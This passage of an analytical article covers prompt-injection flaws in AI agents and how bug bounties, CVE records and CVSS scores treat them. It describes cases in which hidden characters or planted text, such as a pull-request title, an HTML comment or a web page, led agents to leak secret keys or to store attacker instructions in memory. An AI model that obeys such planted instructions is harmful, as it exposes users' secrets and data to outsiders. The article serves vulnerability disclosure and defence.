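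A central fix would also protect applications whose developers have never heard of the problem. Rehberger had to report the same behaviour separately for Jules, Amp and Amazon Q, and each company then had to decide what to do. A filter in the Claude or Gemini API would have protected every application built on that API, including those nobody had tested. The filter would disrupt little, because tag characters have few legitimate uses.

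Waiting also gives a flaw time to become more serious. When Google received the first report in February 2024, Gemini was not very good at following hidden instructions. By Gemini 2.5, it often followed them, so applications that had been fairly safe became vulnerable when they moved to a better model.

The second case is stronger for tag characters. Some attacks use readable text, so a filter can't be the main defence against leaks, but that is a poor reason to leave reviewers unable to see the hidden ones. A filter that is on by default but that analysts can turn off would answer most of the objections. A model that reliably reported hidden text instead of following it would be even more helpful. Until all model makers offer one or the other, application developers have to clean their own input.

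### What bug bounties pay for

In Rehberger's examples up to December 2024, vendors usually acted when a flaw could leak data, and were slower when an injection only changed what the user read. Microsoft fixed the Copilot leak about five months after his report, and Amazon stopped its business assistant from displaying links. But Google had still not resolved his June 2023 report that a planted document could make its AI feature in Google Docs display a scam message.

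Current bounty rules make a similar distinction:

| Programme | Hidden text only changes the model's answer | Hidden text makes an agent leak data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Probably out of scope | Not stated |
| Google, October 2025 | Out of scope | In scope, up to $15,000 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Out of scope unless it causes real harm | In scope if it works at least half the time |
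| 0DIN | Counts as a model flaw | In scope, $1,000 to $5,000 |

Google's bug bounty apparently pays for the harm that a prompt injection causes and excludes injections that produce only bad text. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injection is out of scope, because Google does not consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues". But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two injections that qualify, one that unlocks a door and one that sends summaries of a person's email to the attacker. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty programme for generative AI, asks whether the attacker can read data, change it or run code through the application.

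A vendor may pay nothing for a report of a serious leak it already knows about. Willison (2025) reports that Google listed data leaks and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as "known issues". Google said it was working on them, but people who reported new examples could not claim a reward.

Anthropic's policy is the most ambiguous. It excludes social engineering and "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and invented facts, but does not mention prompt injection. A leak caused by hidden text could therefore count as either a security flaw in the product or a problem with the model's response. The classification also affects publication, because Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new reports in May 2026 and moved that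 work into the main bug bounty.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text hijacks an agent and makes it leak private data, even if the problem does not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

That threshold spares staff from investigating one-off results, but it excludes many attacks that would work in practice. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of an injection that succeeds 8% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 such emails has about an 81% chance that at least one will work. The highest success rate that Graves measured without hints, 11%, is also far below OpenAI's requirement.

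Low success rates also make repairs hard to check. Suppose a vendor tests its repair ten times against the attack that succeeds 8% of the time and sees no leak. An unrepaired product would pass the same test 43% of the time. The vendor would need 36 attempts without a leak to bring that figure down to 5%.

A finder can improve a report's chances of being accepted by starting with the harm. Most of these programmes cover a flaw described as "a stranger's file can make the agent send a secret key to an outside server", but if the report starts with "the model reads invisible characters", the vendor may reply that this is how the model behaves. The finder should also state whether the attack works with readable text, because otherwise the vendor might remove only the hidden characters and leave the leak open.

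### Paid reports without public warnings

Some vendors accept a report and pay for it but never warn users. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes three attacks by researcher Aonan Guan on agents that work with GitHub projects. In one, Guan used the title of a pull request to make Anthropic's code-review agent post secret keys in a public comment. In another, Guan hid instructions for GitHub's Copilot agent in an HTML comment.

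Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. Guan confirmed that it could. Although Anthropic rated the flaw critical, it paid $100 in November and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first called the Copilot attack a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount for a similar attack on its Gemini agent.

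None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, the public number security teams use to track a flaw. AWS also told Rehberger that it would issue neither for Amazon Q. Software that scans a company's systems for known flaws relies on these records, so a team still running an old version of one of these agents would get no alert.

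## How a flaw gets a CVE number and a severity score

When Rehberger published the Slack leak in June 2025, he expected no CVE from Anthropic. But on 2 July, VulnCheck published it as CVE-2025-34072 and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger had scored it 7.5.

If a vendor declines to assign a flaw a CVE number, someone else can sometimes assign one anyway. The severity score comes from a separate system, in which a few debatable answers can change the same leak's rating from "medium" to "critical".

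### Who assigns the numbers

The CVE Program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, so that people discussing the flaw know they mean the same one. At a July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first (CVE Program, 2026).

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers and publish the records. CNAs include software makers, research companies, national response teams and bug bounty companies. Each has a scope, such as its own products, and a supervising organisation called a Root. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to number a flaw to the CNA whose scope fits it best, which is often the vendor.

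Anthropic was not a CNA in 2025. It became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). VulnCheck was already a CNA, and the CVE Program allowed it to cover flaws that it discovered or that others reported to it, unless they fell within another CNA's scope. VulnCheck therefore didn't need Anthropic's agreement to assign a CVE number.

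Today, a finder would have to approach Anthropic first if Anthropic's scope as a CNA covers the retired server. If the flaw was already public and Anthropic refused or didn't answer within 72 hours, a Root would have to decide whether it was a vulnerability and, if so, tell another CNA to assign it a CVE number. If the flaw was still private and Anthropic found no vulnerability, the finder would have to open a formal dispute.

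### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read data, alter it or stop a system from working. The Slack leak qualifies because it lets a stranger obtain a secret key.

Which product has the vulnerability is less obvious, because Slack makes the request that leaks the key. Under the CVE rules, if another product's function can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. Otherwise, the function gets a single number. Slack lets developers turn off previews for each message, so the MCP server gets the number. Another agent that posts to Slack with previews on would need a separate one.

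CNAs should also treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, particularly when the result would surprise users. They may exempt defaults that are well documented and widely known. Slack documents its link previews, but a user who restricts an agent to one private channel is unlikely to expect the channel to contact outside servers.

A clear warning to users can lead a CNA to reject a CVE number. CVE-2026-35022 concerned a Claude Code mode that runs without asking the user questions. According to Vulners, the CNA rejected the number because Claude Code's help text warned people to use that mode only in trusted directories. A rejected number stays on the CVE list so that people know not to use it.

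The rules forbid CNAs to decide whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, and they list AI as an example. A CNA therefore can't refuse a number just because a language model was involved in the leak. But the rules also advise against assigning numbers to ways of bypassing a detector that is imperfect by nature. A new phrase that fools a prompt-injection classifier wouldn't normally get its own number, while a leak that depends on a faulty link filter could.

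In October 2025, the CVE programme's AI Working Group presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The flaw in the Slack server fits this pattern, since two lines of ordinary code fix it.

### Why the number is older than the report

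VulnCheck's record shows that it reserved the number six weeks before Rehberger told Anthropic about the leak:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | VulnCheck reserves CVE-2025-34072 |
| 27 May | Rehberger reports the leak to Anthropic |
| 29 May | Anthropic archives the server |
| June | Rehberger publishes his advisory |
| 2 July, 13:46 UTC | VulnCheck publishes the record |
| 2 July, 20:29 UTC | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adds its own assessment |

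A CNA can reserve a batch of CVE numbers before it knows which flaws they will identify. VulnCheck probably took this number from such a batch, so the April date isn't evidence that anyone knew about the leak then.

*Vulnerability Status*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, defines a reserved record as one whose details have not yet been published. The record becomes published when the CNA adds the details and releases them. Some CNAs reserve a number only for a particular flaw. OpenAI, for example, often reserves one after confirming a report and starting work on a fix (OpenAI, 2025). A reservation date can therefore mean different things at different CNAs.

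### Reading the record

The record contains the information that a security team or its software would use to find the flaw:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vendor and product | Anthropic, Slack MCP Server |
| Part of the product | Message content, in posts and replies |
| Affected versions | "0", with all others "unaffected" by default |
| Weakness classes | CWE-200 and CWE-20 |
| Attack pattern | CAPEC-34, HTTP response splitting |
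| References | Rehberger's article and VulnCheck's advisory |
| Credit | "wunderwuzzi of Embrace The Red", Rehberger's pseudonym |

The version field is the most serious weakness. Software that follows the format strictly will read "0" as version 0 alone and treat every other version as safe, though a human reader may guess that it means every version. VulnCheck could have covered all versions with a range that starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

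The record also lacks the "unsupported-when-assigned" tag, which the current rules require CNAs to add when a record covers only products that no longer receive fixes. VulnCheck's description calls the server "deprecated", which helps human readers, but a program that searches for the tag will miss the record. Rule changes do not apply to records published earlier, but a CNA can still improve an old record.

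The attack pattern, HTTP response splitting, looks like a mistake. In that attack, an attacker inserts line breaks that make a browser or another machine read one server reply as two, and nothing like that happens in the Slack leak.

The references are more useful. Rehberger's article explains the attack and gives a two-line fix. According to a public copy of VulnCheck's record, no vendor fix or workaround is available. Anthropic has provided neither, but a reader who stops at the record will miss Rehberger's fix.

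### Other numbers for the same flaw

Other databases have copied the record and given it their own identifiers:

| Identifier | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| GHSA-gmx5-crwh-6vxg | GitHub's advisory database |
| EUVD-2025-19718 | The European Union's vulnerability database |
| GCVE-0-2025-34072 | GCVE, a decentralised alternative to the CVE Program |

These identifiers all refer to the same flaw, and having several of them is not independent confirmation of it. *ghsa-gmx5-crwh-6vxg* (2025), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, shows that GitHub's entry repeats VulnCheck's description, that GitHub has not reviewed the entry, and that its list of affected packages is empty. A tool that compares a project's packages with that list would find no match, even if the project used the server.

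GCVE lets its numbering authorities publish without a central body. GCVE (2026) reports that seven more joined between late May and mid-August 2026. GCVE's identifier for the Slack leak is the CVE number with a prefix, so the two are easy to match.

### Would the class for prompt injection fit better?

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause flaws. CWE-200, exposing sensitive information to someone who should not have it, describes the result of the Slack leak but not its cause. CWE-20, failing to check input properly, is closer to the cause because the server posts whatever link the agent writes. However, checking the message would be harder than turning off previews.

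A newer class, CWE-1427, covers software that puts untrusted text into a language model's prompt without making it safe. CIRCL's *CWE 1427* lists "prompt injection" as another name for it and places it under command injection. The class has already been used for a data theft flaw. CVE-2024-3303 describes a flaw in GitLab, whose software hosts programming projects, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection, and CIRCL's copy of the record gives CWE-1427 as the class.

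For the Slack leak, CWE-1427 describes the flaw in the agent better than the one in the server. Claude Code put the source file, including its hidden instruction, into the model's context. The Slack server received a finished message and posted it with link previews on. It builds no prompt, so its developers have none to sanitize.

According to a note in CIRCL's copy of the catalogue, indirect prompt injection may need a class other than CWE-1427 if the real mistake was trusting a third party's text. VulnCheck could still have added CWE-1427 as a contributing cause, since a record may list several classes. People searching for prompt-injection flaws would then find the record. A class for insecure defaults would best describe the part that Rehberger repaired.

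### Working out 8.6 and 7.5

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical". A line of abbreviations called a vector records the answers, so anyone can check the score.

Rehberger asked several chatbots to score the leak. Under version 3.1, ChatGPT and Grok both gave the same eight answers:

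| Part | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| AV:N | The attack works over a network | 0.85 |
| AC:L | It needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:N | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| UI:N | Nobody else has to take part | 0.85 |
| S:C | The harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component ("scope changed") | Changes the formula |
| C:H | The loss of confidentiality is high | 0.56 |
| I:N and A:N | The attack alters nothing and stops nothing | 0 |

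The calculation has two halves, one for how easy the attack is and one for its effects:

1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
2. With scope changed, impact is 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 3.993.
3. The formula adds the two and multiplies by 1.08, which gives 1.08 × (3.887 + 3.993) = 8.51.
4. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 8.6.

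With scope unchanged, impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and the sum of exploitability and impact isn't multiplied by 1.08. That sum is 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. This matches Rehberger's score, although he didn't publish his vector.

ChatGPT gave a score of 9.1 and Grok gave 9.3, but both chose reasonable vectors that produce a score of 8.6. Grok added three optional parts to its vector, but the values it chose don't affect the score. A score of 9.3 would be correct if the attack could also alter a little data (I:L), and 9.1 would fit an attack with high effects on both confidentiality and integrity and no change of scope. Anyone who uses a model to score a flaw should therefore put the vector into a CVSS calculator.

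Scope can be scored as changed because the vulnerable component is the MCP server, while the key came from a project file on the developer's machine. Someone who treats the agent and its tools as one system could reasonably score it as unchanged.

"Nobody else has to take part" is also debatable, because a user asked the agent to read the attacker's file in both of Rehberger's demonstrations. If that counts as taking part, the scores fall from 8.6 to 7.4 and from 7.5 to 6.5. The original answer is right for an automated testing system that nobody is watching.

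CVSS also has no metric for how often an attack works, so an injection that succeeds in 8% of attempts can get the same score as one that always succeeds. A scorer could account for this by rating attack complexity as high, which would lower a score of 8.6 to 6.8, but the attack may not be very difficult for someone who can retry at will.

### Do high integrity and availability effects suit a data leak?

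VulnCheck used CVSS 4.0, so its 9.3 is not directly comparable with Rehberger's 7.5. Version 4.0 replaces the scope metric with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. VulnCheck rated the loss of confidentiality on the Slack server as high, with no other harm to the server. For other systems, it rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high (SC:H/SI:H/SA:H).

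The high rating for confidentiality loss is easy to defend, because the agent could send out keys, files and messages from elsewhere. The ratings for integrity and availability are much harder to justify, because the leak itself changes no data and stops no system. An attacker might use a stolen key to delete a company's database, but that would be a separate attack whose effects depended on what the key gave access to. In its own description, VulnCheck mentions only the loss of private data.

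These two ratings have surprisingly little effect on the score. Version 4.0 sorts vectors into groups, gives each group a starting score and makes small adjustments within it. One high effect on other systems is enough to place the leak in its group. The scores compare as follows:

| Version and assumptions | Score | Severity |
|---|---:|---|
| 4.0, VulnCheck's vector | 9.3 | Critical |
| 4.0, other systems lose only confidentiality | 9.2 | Critical |
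| 4.0, no harm to other systems | 8.7 | High |
| 3.1, scope changed | 8.6 | High |
| 3.1, scope unchanged | 7.5 | High |
| 3.1, scope changed, user takes part | 7.4 | High |
| 3.1, scope unchanged, user takes part | 6.5 | Medium |

VulnCheck's ratings for integrity and availability are probably wrong, but correcting them would lower the score by only a tenth of a point. The score depends far more on the CVSS version and on how the scorer treats effects on other systems.

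CISA's assessment is less alarming. CISA says that a demonstration exists but attackers cannot automate the attack, and that its technical impact is partial. As of 27 October 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, put this one at 0.43%. That estimate also deserves some caution, because a successful attack would look like normal Slack traffic and might leave little evidence to base an estimate on.

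A team that runs the server should therefore check what its own agent reads and can access before relying on these numbers.

### What the US database adds

The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies every published CVE record. NVD analysts can then add details to a record, which is called enrichment. NVD's *CVE FAQs* lists these details as labels for the references, a CVSS score, weakness classes and standard product names that scanners can match.

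The Slack record got none of this. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) shows VulnCheck's score and classes, but the space for NIST's score reads "NVD assessment not yet provided." The missing product name may have practical effects, because a list that depends on standard product names would miss the flaw. In May 2026, Akaoma's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* listed 27 Anthropic flaws, the earliest from 5 August 2025, so the Slack leak from July was not among them.

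The Slack record's status changed to "Deferred" on 15 April, the same day NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every record. NIST moved all unfinished records from before 1 March 2026 into a category that the website calls "Not Scheduled" and the data service calls "Deferred". The timing suggests that the status changed because of this general policy, not because someone had examined the flaw and judged it unimportant.

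NIST made the change because it could not keep up with the number of new CVE records, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, more than ever before, but the backlog remained. AI has since added to the load by finding more flaws. Epoch AI counted over 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 as in the busiest month before Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April.

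NIST now prioritizes certain records, including those on CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited. The Slack leak is not on that list. NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own score when a CNA has supplied one, so VulnCheck's 9.3 will probably remain the only official score unless someone emails NIST to request another and NIST agrees.

The database can also introduce errors. According to the news page of NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, about 4,500 records had wrong CVSS 4.0 scores, nearly all too high, until a correction in April 2026. The Slack record showed 9.3 both before and after the correction. Its "last modified" date later changed to 17 June, when NIST added new fields to about 95% of all records, so that date doesn't mean anyone had looked at the flaw again.

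### Hosted services and model behaviour

People who run the Slack server have to update their own copies, and a CVE number helps them learn that they need to. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Copilot on its own servers, so customers had no version to check or update to install.

In a newer example, CVE-2026-24301, the security company Varonis found that clicking a link could make Copilot immediately run an attacker's instructions and send out data from the conversation or connected apps. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 8.8, and that it learned of the flaw in December 2025 and fixed it in August 2026 without users having to do anything.

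A CVE number is still useful in such cases. The rules require the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if the product exists only on the vendor's servers, and they let a CNA identify an affected product by dates as well as versions. A customer can then check logs from the period before the repair. In the attack that Varonis described, a web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory, so a customer might want to inspect stored memories even after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

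Not all vendors follow Microsoft's practice. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. This policy makes sense if the main purpose of a CVE is to get users to install an update, but it fits less well with the CVE Program's advice to disclose and number any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, even if users have nothing to install.

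It is harder to assign a CVE number to a model's tendency to obey hidden characters than to either kind of product. A company can change a model's behaviour without announcing a new version, and the same version may obey the characters in one attempt and refuse in the next. Many companies' models share the tendency, and more training may reduce it without removing it. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should track "discrete, fixable weaknesses" in frameworks, APIs and applications, because attacks that work on machine learning systems in general are not flaws in a particular model.

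OpenAI's policy likewise excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour, and Anthropic does not treat a model's obedience to hidden characters as a vulnerability. But the CVE rules don't exempt models. A downloadable model has a fixed version that a record could name. An API that passes tag characters to a model has a specific weakness that can be fixed by filtering them out. Under the rules, CNAs that can't reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning a number.

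The easiest solution is to assign the CVE number to the application. Amazon Q Developer for VS Code, for example, has versions, and its developers could filter the text before the model received it. A CVE record for the program could list the versions that lacked this filter, without anyone having to decide whether the model was at fault.
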